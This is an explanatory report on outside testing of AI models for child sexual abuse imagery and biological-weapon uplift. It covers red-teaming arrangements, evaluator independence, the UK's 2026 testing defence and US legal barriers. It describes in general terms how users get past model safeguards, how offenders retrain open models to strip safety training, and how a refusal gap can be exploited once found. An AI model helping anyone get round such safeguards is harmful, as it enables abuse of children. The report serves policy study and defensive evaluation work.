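# Independent testing of AI models for child abuse imagery and biological weapon uplift

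## What is tested, by whom, and what independent means

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models test them for dangerous uses before release. They bring in outsiders to test for some of these uses, including two of the most serious, producing child sexual abuse images and helping to build a biological weapon. The outside testers include specialist non-profits, government institutes and hired experts, and developers cite their work when they publish the case for releasing a model. The phrase "externally tested" can cover all of these arrangements, from those that mainly give the developer extra staff to those that give readers information the developer had no hand in shaping.

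Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) here means images and videos of the sexual abuse of children, including those made with AI. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds such material online and works to remove it. In the first half of 2026, its analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition of CSAM, 40% more than the just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026), which relayed the Guardian's reporting. The IWF's own announcement (2026) confirms that the half-year count exceeded the 2025 total. Both counts cover only still images. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a larger 2025 figure, 8,029, which includes videos and so can't be compared with the 2026 count. These figures count only what analysts found and assessed, and nobody knows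 how much more exists.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. Biological uplift is uplift in making or using a biological weapon. What the person can do without the model matters as much as what they can do with it. They still have textbooks, search engines and perhaps a degree, so a model that only repeats a textbook they own provides little uplift.

### Who does the work

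Developers use safety training to make a model refuse or avoid harmful requests. The training changes the model, and someone then has to test whether the change worked, although people sometimes speak of the training itself as a kind of test. The change may not last. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, note that users can easily reverse safety training in open-source models, which anyone can download and retrain.

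In computer security, a red team is a group with permission to imitate an attacker (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, 2024). AI researchers use "red-teaming" more broadly, for any deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. A developer's own staff do this to find faults they can repair before release, and developers also hire outsiders to do it. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. Over some months, they had access to several versions of the model at different stages of its safety training. A group this varied will think of failures that a small staff in one city will not, but the developer still sets its brief and decides what to do with its findings.

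A third-party evaluator is a body outside the developer that chooses its own methods and draws its own conclusions about a model. A government institute can do the same job and may add state expertise and secret information. OpenAI drew similar lines when it invited safety researchers to apply for access to unreleased models: OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* lists internal testing, external red-teaming, third-party organisations and government institutes separately. The usual division of control looks like this, though individual contracts depart from it:

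| Activity | Who chooses the test | Who sees the result | Who can publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Nobody: it changes the model and tests nothing | The developer sees the changed model | The developer |
| Internal red-teaming | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Hired outside red-teaming | The developer sets the brief, and the red-teamers improvise within it | The red-teamers see their own part, the developer sees the whole | The developer, as a rule |
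| Third-party evaluation | The evaluator | The evaluator and the developer | The evaluator, minus confidential business information; the developer may publish its own account |
| Government testing | The institute, within the access it has | The institute and the developer, and possibly other parts of the state | The institute, which may keep parts secret |

Testing arrangements that sound alike differ most in the tester's right to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, shows its report to the developer before publication. The developer may identify confidential business information for removal but has no authority to remove a poor result. SecureBio follows AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for access, independence and transparency in outside assessments, and adds its own rules.

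A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, risks and tests, and it often includes a passage on outside testing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. In some cases it writes its own summary of an evaluator's key findings, which it shows to the evaluator before release. This helps check the summary's accuracy, but the company still decides which findings to include. Unless the evaluator has also published a report, readers see only the evidence that the developer selected.

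### How far independence goes

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, divides outsiders' work into three functions in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's own assessment by rerunning the tests or reviewing the method and reasoning. In robustness work, the outsider chooses its own methods. In supplementation, the outsider provides expertise or labour that the developer lacks, which the Forum says is more about extending the developer's capacity than evaluating safety claims. OpenAI groups its third-party collaborations in roughly the same way, as independent evaluations, methodology reviews and sessions in which subject experts probe the model.

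A company can truthfully describe all three kinds of work as third-party assessment, but only robustness work fully meets the definition of third-party evaluation given above. Confirmation is still useful, since the Forum reports that repeat runs often reveal errors in how the developer carried out a test, or a model whose answers change with small changes of wording. But an outsider who repeats the developer's questions is relying on the developer's judgement about what to ask. Supplementation can produce excellent tests without any independent judgement.

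Even an evaluator with full control of its methods depends on the developer for access to the model. The Forum's members engage outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and the developer decides which times and depths those are. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training. It can't compel developers to supply them, so it commits to saying in its public report when its access was too limited. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and charges others nothing. It discloses which companies paid and refuses any payment that depends on the result. These rules address the most obvious conflict of interest, but they do less about a subtler one that Longpre and colleagues raise. Companies pick their own evaluators, so an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful.

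Researchers can also test a model without an invitation once it is released, as any customer could, and Longpre and colleagues list many flaws that outsiders found this way. When they wrote in 2024, the leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and some researchers had lost their accounts without warning. Uninvited testers also see only the finished product. If it declines a request, they often cannot tell whether the model refused, a separate filter caught the request or the interface cut off the reply.

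Developers argue for keeping most testing in-house because their staff know the systems best, and the Forum holds that outside assessments complement internal work without replacing it. The argument has some merit, since a tester who does not know how to get the best out of a model will underrate it. But better knowledge of the system does not answer the objection about incentives. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complained in a keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives outside evaluations a modest purpose, which is to provide additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safety measures.

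Government institutes avoid some of these pressures because they do not depend on developers' fees, but their access can still be short. In late 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both since renamed, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model during what NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* calls a limited period before release. Engineers, scientists and subject specialists ran the tests, and NIST, the American standards agency, published an overview and a longer technical report. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside help particularly useful in classified areas, where a company may lack the data and expertise. A weapons specialist with a security clearance can judge answers that a company's biologist cannot, but the public then has to accept those judgements without seeing the reasons for them.

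### Capability, safeguards and uplift

Readers need to know what a test measured as well as who ran it. A capability test measures what a model can do, ideally with its safeguards removed. A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop harmful use. An uplift study compares how well people perform a task with and without the model.

Suppose a bakery chain puts a chatbot on its website and wants to keep its croissant method from rivals. To test capability, the chain switches off every refusal and filter and asks the chatbot 100 questions about folding butter into dough. It gets 95 right, which gives the chain cause to worry. To test the safeguards, the chain turns them back on and has testers try to coax the method out of the chatbot. They succeed once in 200 attempts, which is a good result. To test uplift, the chain recruits 60 people who have never baked and gives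 half of them the unprotected chatbot and the internet, and the other half the internet alone. After a week, both groups make equally poor croissants. The chatbot can answer questions about the method but gives these beginners no measurable uplift, because they lack practice.

A new version of the chatbot might score the same 95 but also be able to look at a photograph of a failed batch and tell the baker that the butter was too warm. It may then provide uplift even though its quiz score has not changed.

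Specialists in biological testing make the same distinction. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* sets out the plans of an international group convened by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Concordia AI, and it attaches conditions to each kind of finding. A low score can help rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the testers drew out the model's best work. Changing the "reasoning effort" setting, which controls how much work a model does on a problem before it answers, can change the score, and reports do not always give the setting. A safeguard result applies only to the configuration tested and is not evidence that the underlying model lacks the dangerous knowledge. An uplift result depends on who took part, what they had to do, what other resources they had and whether there were enough of them to reveal a difference that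 matters. Sixty novice bakers might be too few, and their results would not show the chain what a trained pastry cook could do with the same chatbot.

An outside evaluator can therefore do honest and competent work without addressing the main worry, which is what the model would do for someone who got past its filters. If the evaluator never had access to a version without safeguards, a finding that the model gave no dangerous help doesn't answer that question.

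NTI adds that none of these evaluations directly measures biological risk. To estimate risk from a score, an analyst must specify who the attacker is, where they work and what steps lead to harm, and must have evidence that the model removes an obstacle along the way or makes the harm worse. This may vary by attacker, since a model might help a beginner past an early obstacle but be of no use to an expert, or the reverse.

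### Why the two harms call for different tests

Generating CSAM is itself the harmful act, and the harm requires no further skill, materials or laboratory. Testing whether a model can generate it therefore means doing what the law forbids. Kale and colleagues point out that intentionally generating CSAM is a crime in the United States, even for someone who only wants to know whether a model can do it. There are also no standard test collections, because it is illegal for researchers to hold the images.

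Testing a safeguard can still break the law, because if the safeguard fails, the tester has made an illegal image, and the tester cannot know beforehand whether it will fail. Kale and colleagues say that even prompting a model directly for such an image is illegal in the United States.

Offenders retrain AI models on existing abuse images to make new images resembling particular victims, and they turn innocent photographs of children into blackmail material. Each new realistic image also adds to the material police must search to find children who are in danger now. Testers who see these images risk trauma.

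Models need to be tested even if developers try to clean the training data. Removing every abuse image from a very large collection is hard, and Kale and colleagues warn that a model may combine things it learned separately, such as adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children. Britain has created a technology testing defence, which protects authorised testers from prosecution for CSAM and related offences. Elsewhere, a developer can test a proxy concept, meaning a harmless subject in place of the illegal one, or leave the model's ability to produce CSAM untested. Kale and colleagues find that developers report doing one or the other.

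In biological testing, the model's output is information, such as an explanation, a plan or a diagnosis of why an experiment failed. A qualified tester can generally obtain this output, score it and store it securely without hurting anyone. How dangerous it is depends on later physical work. NTI notes that higher scores on knowledge tests may be weak evidence of added risk if an attacker still lacks materials, hands-on expertise or laboratory capacity. Evidence that a model can troubleshoot failures or operate scientific tools may count for more, if it helps someone complete a step they otherwise could not. Biological testers can therefore run the test but then face a dispute over what the score means, which testers of image models largely avoid.

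The biological tester also has to decide how much to publish, because a set of hard questions about weapons, with marked answers, is dangerous. NTI bars members of its working group from sharing exact prompts, ways around safeguards or laboratory protocols, even with one another. In an article summarised by the UK AISI (the British government's institute), Canada's AI Safety Institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators state a test's purpose and method clearly but withhold the sensitive data.

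Withholding the questions protects the accuracy of the test as well as the public. Once questions are public, a developer may train its next model on them, in which case a high score reflects memory. SecureBio therefore keeps a holdout set of test questions that it shares with nobody. It regularly compares scores on those questions with scores on the rest, and a gap would suggest a leak.

Because the questions are secret, outsiders cannot check whether they were hard enough, or whether they concerned steps that really hold an attacker back. A report can make up for some of this by describing a test in detail without printing it, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what a model report should disclose about chemical and biological tests. Attendees at a meeting on evaluation practice, which the UK AISI wrote up, left open how much evaluators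 should share beyond that. When the questions stay hidden, readers have to rely on whoever chose them and marked the answers, so it matters much more whether that was the developer.

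## The United Kingdom's legal defence for testing models on child abuse imagery

### Why the law blocked testing

In Britain it is a crime to make a realistic image of child sexual abuse, whether with a camera or an AI model. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", which are images that look like photographs, however they were made. The UK government's factsheet on the new law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), confirms that creating, possessing and distributing AI-generated abuse images are all offences. Cartoons and other unrealistic images come under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which sets a different threshold, according to *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026). Three of that paper's four authors work at the UK AISI.

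These offences apply to testers as well. There are exceptions for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator, but none designed for companies checking their own products or charities checking someone else's. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), in which the Home Office explained the problem to Parliament, says companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test what a model can produce. A press release issued the same day, the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), said that developers could not carry out such tests at all. The difference matters little in practice, because few companies would ask their staff to risk prosecution.

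Developers therefore could not directly check whether a safeguard had failed or a repair had worked. They and the child-safety charities relied on indirect methods, such as testing proxy concepts.

### From a narrow power to a wide one

The Crime and Policing Bill contained a small testing power before the government rewrote it. Clause 63 would have let ministers authorise tests to investigate CSA image-generators, tools built or adapted to produce child sexual abuse images. The minister or a person named in regulations would have carried out the tests.

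On 12 November 2025 the government proposed two new clauses to replace that power. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister in charge of the bill in the House of Lords, described them in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). They would extend testing to other kinds of child sexual abuse, such as advice on grooming, and to extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent. Ministers would also no longer have to name each tester in regulations, because the Home Office wanted to add or replace testers without waiting for new regulations.

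The government announced the clauses alongside IWF figures showing that reports of AI-generated CSAM rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report is a web page, which may hold one image or many, so the headline figure did not show the number or severity of individual images and videos. The notes to the press release show that their total fell from 6,459 to 5,560, while the number in the most severe category rose from 2,621 to 3,086. The case for testing does not depend on which count is used.

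SHLA's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) records that the bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. The two clauses became sections 111 and 112, which came into force on 29 June.

### What section 111 allows

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) allows the Secretary of State, a senior government minister, to make regulations that provide defences for people the minister has authorised to carry out "technology testing activities". Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations in draft. The section protects a tester only once the regulations have been made and the minister has then authorised that tester.

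The defence covers testing for either of two purposes. The first is to investigate whether someone made or adapted technology to create prohibited material, as when an investigator examines a suspicious model found on an offender's computer. The second is to test whether technology can be used to create such material, as when a developer checks whether its general image model will produce CSAM. The wording does not mention safeguards, so it seems wide enough to cover both capability tests and safeguard tests. It also covers activities "in connection with" testing, which could include storing the results, though the regulations will have to settle which activities qualify.

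"Prohibited material" means anything that could give rise to one of the offences listed in section 112. These are the offences for England and Wales:

| Subject of the offence | Where the offence is found |
|---|---|
| Indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs of children | Protection of Children Act 1978, section 1(1)(a) to (c); Criminal Justice Act 1988, section 160(1) |
| Other prohibited images of children | Coroners and Justice Act 2009, section 62 |
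| CSA image-generators | Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 46A |
| Manuals on abusing children | Serious Crime Act 2015, section 69 |
| Sharing, creating or requesting intimate images | Sexual Offences Act 2003, sections 66B(1), 66E(1) and 66F(1) and (2) |
| Extreme pornography, and pornography showing strangulation or suffocation | Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, sections 63 and 67A |
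| Obscene publications, and indecent messages on public networks | Obscene Publications Act 1959, section 2; Communications Act 2003, section 127(1) |

The list includes manuals, so the defence could protect someone testing whether a chatbot will write advice on abusing a child, as well as someone testing an image model. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists of similar offences.

Section 112's list omits at least two new offences. The first, created by the same Act, is possessing pornography that shows sexual activity with a person who is, or is pretending to be, under 16. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives 6 November 2026 as the date this offence took effect and explains that it applies to AI images if a reasonable person would think they showed real people. A tester might be able to use the offence's separate defence for people with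 a legitimate reason. The second, described by Mai and colleagues, concerns tools that make intimate images of adults without consent. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation, with Parliament's approval.

### Who may test, and on what terms

The Act sets no qualifications for a tester. The government's announcement mentioned AI developers and charities such as the IWF, and the Home Office memorandum adds that a minister could authorise someone inside a government department. A developer testing its own model could therefore have the same legal protection as a charity with no stake in the result. If a developer reports testing "under section 111", readers will know that the testing was lawful but not who did it.

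Section 111 also gives testers no right of access. An authorised charity could test a model that is already public, but it would need the developer's agreement to test one before release or with the safeguards removed.

The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation or let the minister set them case by case. They may also allow the minister to change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. They may impose fees to recover the government's costs, and they may create criminal offences for breaking a condition, punishable only by a fine. The Home Office said it wanted the power to create offences in case an authorised tester seriously failed to follow the safety conditions, but it had not yet decided whether the scheme would need such an offence.

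The section does not require a tester to publish results, send them to a regulator or repair the model. A minister might be able to require some of this through conditions, so whether the public learns anything from the tests depends largely on the regulations.

The memorandum of November 2025 described a bill, but it is a fairly reliable guide to the Act. Its account of the definition of testing, the conditions, the fines and the fees matches the enacted section 111. However, it also refers to a third new clause, on authorisations, and explains that individual authorisations would need no vote in Parliament. The Act has no such clause alongside sections 111 and 112, and instead covers authorisations in section 111. The practical position appears to be the same, since Parliament votes on the regulations and the minister picks the testers.

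The scheme will cover the whole United Kingdom. Ministers in London must consult the Scottish government and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice before making regulations on matters devolved to them, but do not need their consent. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) includes a report by a committee that asked why consent was not required. The UK government replied that separate powers could lead to different rules for testers in different places, and that waiting for consent could slow the scheme down. The committee noted that governments often make rules consistent by passing matching legislation in each parliament. It accepted the power in principle and left a fuller judgement to the Scottish Parliament's criminal justice committee.

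### The offence of making an image-generator

Before the Act, British law punished people for making abuse images with AI but not for building a model specifically to make them. Some offenders were selling the models they had retrained. According to the government's factsheet, the IWF found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likeness of 128 named victims.

Section 72 makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for use in creating CSA images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A thing can be a program, electronic information or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who agreed to it or knowingly allowed it is guilty too.

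The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the tool to do. Mai and colleagues point out that it covers tools produced with the intention of creating CSAM, not tools that merely could. A general image model that sometimes produces CSAM when a user gets past its filters is therefore not a CSA image-generator, and failing a test under section 111 would not make it illegal. The factsheet states that the offence will not criminalise AI developers.

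Proving intention may be hard. Mai and colleagues give the example of police who seize a computer with an image generator on it but find no prompts, images or messages to show what the generator was for. A technical test might show that the model produces CSAM much more readily than other models, which would suggest that someone had specialised it. There have been no prosecutions, so nobody yet knows how much evidence of this kind a court would need.

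The offence has its own defences, and the accused person has to prove them:

- The person received the generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. This applies only to possession.
- The person did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was. This applies to possessing, supplying and offering to supply.
- The person acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world.
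- The person belonged to one of the intelligence agencies and was doing its work.
- The person worked for Ofcom, or was helping it, on its online safety duties.

Internet providers are also protected when they only carry or store users' material, provided they remove a generator promptly once they know about it.

An outside tester studying a seized generator might try to rely on the defence for preventing crime, which applies to the generator offence. But running the tool could also produce images that are illegal under other laws. Section 111 could protect the tester against both charges, which is why section 112 lists the generator offence beside the image offences.

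It is unclear whether the generator offence itself is in force. The official text of 25 August 2026 still listed no start date for section 72. Other offences in the Act took effect on 6 November, and section 72 may have taken effect with them.

### A defence that nobody can use yet

Sections 111 and 112 came into force in June 2026, but they only create a power to make regulations. In November 2026 Mai and colleagues described the defence as commenced but "not yet operational". They work at a government institute that tests AI models, so they are well placed to know. They add that neither England and Wales nor the United States, the two jurisdictions they studied, offers researchers a widely usable and lawful way to test whether a system can produce CSAM.

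The government does not appear to have published draft regulations, opened a consultation on them or named an authorised tester. In November 2025 it promised to bring together experts in AI and child safety to design safeguards for the testing, including ways to protect sensitive data, stop illegal images from leaking and look after the researchers who might see them. The difficulty of this task may explain some of the delay. A year after the announcement, a British developer that deliberately makes an abuse image to test its model faces much the same legal risk as before.

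No developer can yet truthfully claim that anyone has tested its model under the new defence. A claim that a model has been "tested for CSAM" in Britain must refer to another kind of test, or to work under one of the older exceptions.

### Permission or obligation

Supporters of a voluntary power argue that the law was the main obstacle to testing. When Lord Hanson introduced the clauses on 27 November 2025, he told the Lords that a company could use the defence to understand what its models can do, find their weaknesses and design out harmful outputs (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). The IWF's chief executive, Kerry Smith, welcomed the plan, saying it could be a "vital step" towards making products safe before release. A voluntary scheme with few members also limits how many people handle illegal images. Ministers can vet a small group closely, but could not easily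 do the same for every company that offers an AI service.

The scheme's weakness is that it helps companies that want to test but doesn't require others to do so. A company with poor safeguards has the least reason to apply. The NSPCC, a children's charity, called for mandatory testing instead. Baroness Kidron, who led the campaign for it in the Lords, objected that the government's clauses gave "permission, not obligation".

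Her first proposal, Amendment 266, would have required every online service, including generative AI services, to assess the likelihood that people could use it to create CSA images (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Services covered by the Online Safety Act 2023, the law on illegal and harmful content online, would have reported risks to Ofcom and agreed steps to reduce them. Others would have done the same with the National Crime Agency, and could have faced a penalty of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, for failing to agree steps or carry them out.

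She returned with a revised version, Amendment 209, on 2 March 2026. The debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), shows that the amendment would have required providers to report risks within 48 hours and reduce them within 14 days. According to an explanatory note published by UK Parliament, it was proposed because the bill banned models designed to make CSA images, but people could still use general-purpose models to make them.

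Peers who supported the amendment described what such images do to children. One spoke of a 16-year-old boy who had contacted Childline after someone made fake sexual images of him and demanded £200 not to send them to his friends. Another argued that a legal duty to assess the risk would help parents who sued a company for damages. The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones wanted companies to check their models before release, because enforcement comes after a child has already been harmed.

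Lord Hanson replied that the testing defence would already help companies covered by the Online Safety Act to carry out the risk assessments that the Act requires. He said a second set of duties would duplicate that system and create legal uncertainty, and that police resources were better spent on protecting children and arresting offenders. As an alternative, he offered a government amendment to bring more AI chatbots under the Act.

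Baroness Kidron answered that the chatbot amendment did not cover the same ground. She said officials at a meeting that day had been unable to confirm that it would apply to generative models in general. The Online Safety Act did leave a gap. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026), a legal briefing written shortly before the debate, reports Ofcom's view that the Act generally did not cover images a chatbot made without searching the internet. The exceptions were pornographic images, for which the service needed age checks, and images that users could share with one another on the service.

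The Conservative front bench raised a different problem, asking what standard companies would have to meet when they carried out the assessments themselves, and what would happen if the work was superficial. The question was fair because the amendment required a risk assessment but no outside test, so a company could have complied by writing a document about its own model. If Parliament wanted independent evidence, it would also have to decide who does the testing and who sees the results.

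The Lords rejected Amendment 209 by 145 votes to 121, as UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) records. The government's point about duplication was reasonable for services already under the Online Safety Act, but the government did not answer the concern about models outside it. Still, Parliament could hardly require companies to test directly for CSAM while the test itself might be a crime, so a working defence has to come first, whether or not there should be a duty to test.

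Ofcom has since strengthened the rules for platforms. The Society for Computers and Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* describes measures that include banning users who generate or share CSAM and making wider use of software that recognises known images. They should take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves them. The measures concern what happens on a platform, which can comply without anyone having tested the model that made the images.

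### What a clean result would prove

If the regulations take effect, an authorised charity might make 1,000 attempts to produce CSAM with an image model and get none. That result would be better evidence than anyone can lawfully get today, but it would not show that the model never produces CSAM.

Call the chance of failure on each attempt *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the result can reasonably allow, a statistician looks for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

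(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*. With 1,000 clean attempts the bound is 0.3%, so the model could still produce up to 3,000 abuse images in a million similar attempts.

| Clean attempts | Highest plausible failure rate | Images in a million similar attempts |
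|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | up to 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | up to 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | up to 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | up to 3 |

The bound is the highest rate the test does not rule out, not an estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower or even zero. A popular service might handle a million requests quickly, so even a tiny bound can be consistent with a great deal of harm.

More attempts would narrow the bound but could also create more illegal images. If a model fails 1% of the time, a test of 10,000 attempts will create about 100 illegal images, which someone must store securely or destroy. Testers could stop at the first failure if they only wanted to know whether failure was possible, but they would have to continue to measure how often it happened.

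The attempts must also be independent. A tester might write ten requests and reword each 100 times. If the model treats all versions of a request alike, the 1,000 attempts provide little more evidence than ten, and ten attempts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. Readers therefore need to know how different the attempts were from one another, as well as how many there were.

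The calculation's hardest assumption to defend is that future users will make "similar attempts", meaning the same kinds of request as the testers, in the same proportions. Ordinary users might come close to this, but a determined offender will not, because he will look at each result and change his approach until something works.

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 kinds of request, all equally common. It always refuses 999 of them and always complies with the other one. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, and a test of 1,000 random attempts would miss the fault about 37% of the time. An offender who finds the fault can get an image on every attempt from then on and can tell others how, so the average failure rate greatly understates how often the model fails for him.

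Offenders can also retrain a downloadable model or combine it with other tools that are harmless on their own, and Mai and colleagues note that the developer can no longer see what they do with it. A clean result for the original model does not cover the modified system. To assess that system, a tester would have to make similar changes and test again.

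## Testing in the United States, where the law gives testers no exemption

American developers who test whether an image model will produce CSAM face much the same legal risk as British ones, but unlike them have no forthcoming legal defence. In November 2026 Mai and colleagues found no exemption for testers in federal or state law. American law is also harder to apply than British law, because the US Constitution protects some images that Britain bans.

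### What federal law forbids

The clearest case is a "morphed" image, made by using a computer to turn an innocent photograph of an identifiable child into a sexual one. This has been a federal crime for about 30 years. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University who studies the law on AI-generated CSAM, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'*, that the appeals courts that have considered morphed images have largely held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech does not protect them. Even if nobody touched the child, the image invades the child's privacy and causes lasting distress.

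The law treats images of imaginary children differently. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that purely synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which bans obscene synthetic images. Courts decide what is obscene using the test from *Miller v. California* (1973). They ask whether an average person, applying community standards, would find that the material appeals to a prurient interest, whether it is patently offensive, and whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Mai and colleagues point out that these judgements depend on context, so nobody can make them from the image alone. A tester could argue that an image made to check a safeguard has scientific value, but would have to do so as a defendant.

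Prosecutors use the obscenity law against AI images, and Pfefferkorn has seen at least half a dozen such cases involving children who do not exist. In *United States v. Anderegg*, federal prosecutors in Wisconsin charged a man with making obscene images of fictional minors with Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, a law firm's guide, reports that in 2025 the court let the production and distribution charges proceed. It dismissed only the charge of private possession, because of a constitutional rule that protects some possession inside the home. That rule would be of little help to a developer's tester, who would be producing the image, and probably at work.

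Federal law also covers images indistinguishable from those of a real child. A lifelike picture of an imaginary child could fit that description and still be protected speech under *Ashcroft* if it is not obscene.

| What the image shows | Position under federal law |
|---|---|
| A real, identifiable child | Clearly illegal |
| An imaginary child, in an obscene image | Illegal to make or distribute, though the Constitution may protect possession at home |
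| An imaginary child, lifelike but not obscene | Uncertain, because the statute and *Ashcroft* point in different directions |
| An imaginary child, neither lifelike nor obscene | Generally protected speech |

Testers can't know in advance which row of the table an image will fall under, because someone who asks for an imaginary child doesn't know how explicit the result will be or whether the face will belong to a real person. Mai and colleagues describe a study of six systems that used synthetic faces, in which researchers could match some of those faces to real ones in the training data. Human reviewers disagreed with some of the matches, so it is unclear how close a likeness must be for a child to count as identifiable.

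Prompting a model for CSAM can itself be illegal. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that such a prompt technically amounts to requesting the production of CSAM, so a tester may have broken the law even if the model refuses.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes red-teaming with CSAM, "even simulated", as illegal in the United States. This is broader than the law, since Pfefferkorn (2024) concluded in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated material. But a company has little to gain from finding the exact legal boundary, and its staff could go to prison if it got it wrong.

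### The duty to report

Federal law requires online platforms to report CSAM to the CyberTipline once they become aware of it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house, runs the CyberTipline. The law does not require platforms to search for the material, as Pfefferkorn has noted elsewhere.

Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* warns that a company that inspects its model's outputs to improve safety may have to report any apparent CSAM it finds. If a developer's test produced such an image, the developer might then have to report something its own employee had made, and the report would be evidence of the offence. A developer that never tested would have nothing to report, so the rules give companies a reason not to test.

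Reports of test images could cause trouble for investigators too. In Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025), Pfefferkorn wrote that platforms send NCMEC AI-generated files without labelling them as AI-generated, although the form has a box for this. An unlabelled test image could send the police looking for a child who does not exist. The STOP CSAM Act, which a Senate committee had approved by then, would require platforms to say whether an image is AI-generated if that information is reasonably available. A platform that knowingly left it out could face a civil penalty of $50,000 to $250,000. Pfefferkorn objected that the wording was broad enough to cover even minor edits to real abuse images. She also warned that moderators would have to spend longer looking at disturbing images to decide whether they were real, and would still make mistakes. A developer reporting images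 from its own test would already know that they were AI-generated.

By August 2025, 45 states had their own laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM, according to a count cited in OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026). Tennessee also makes it a crime to knowingly possess a tool designed to create CSAM, so a researcher there who downloaded a suspected abuse model to study it might commit an offence before running it.

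Sources disagree about whether any state protects testers. Mai and colleagues list no state exemption, but *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that states including Arkansas exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because a state exemption cannot protect anyone from federal prosecution.

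### What the fear of prosecution does

According to Stanford HAI's *How Do We Protect Children in the Age of AI?*, Shelby Grossman, Riana Pfefferkorn and Sunny Liu studied the effect of these laws in a May 2025 report. Between June 2024 and February 2025 they interviewed 52 people, mostly in the United States. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, lists the largest groups as nine employees of non-governmental organisations, eight staff at online platforms (including AI companies), eight groups that train schools in online safety, seven academics and six current or former law enforcement officers. The rest included state legislators and their aides, three NCMEC employees and two people who were victims as children.

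The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a study that found legal risk was hindering CSAM red-teaming at mainstream AI developers. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that employees did not want to go to prison for doing their jobs, and that their companies worried about the law and bad publicity.

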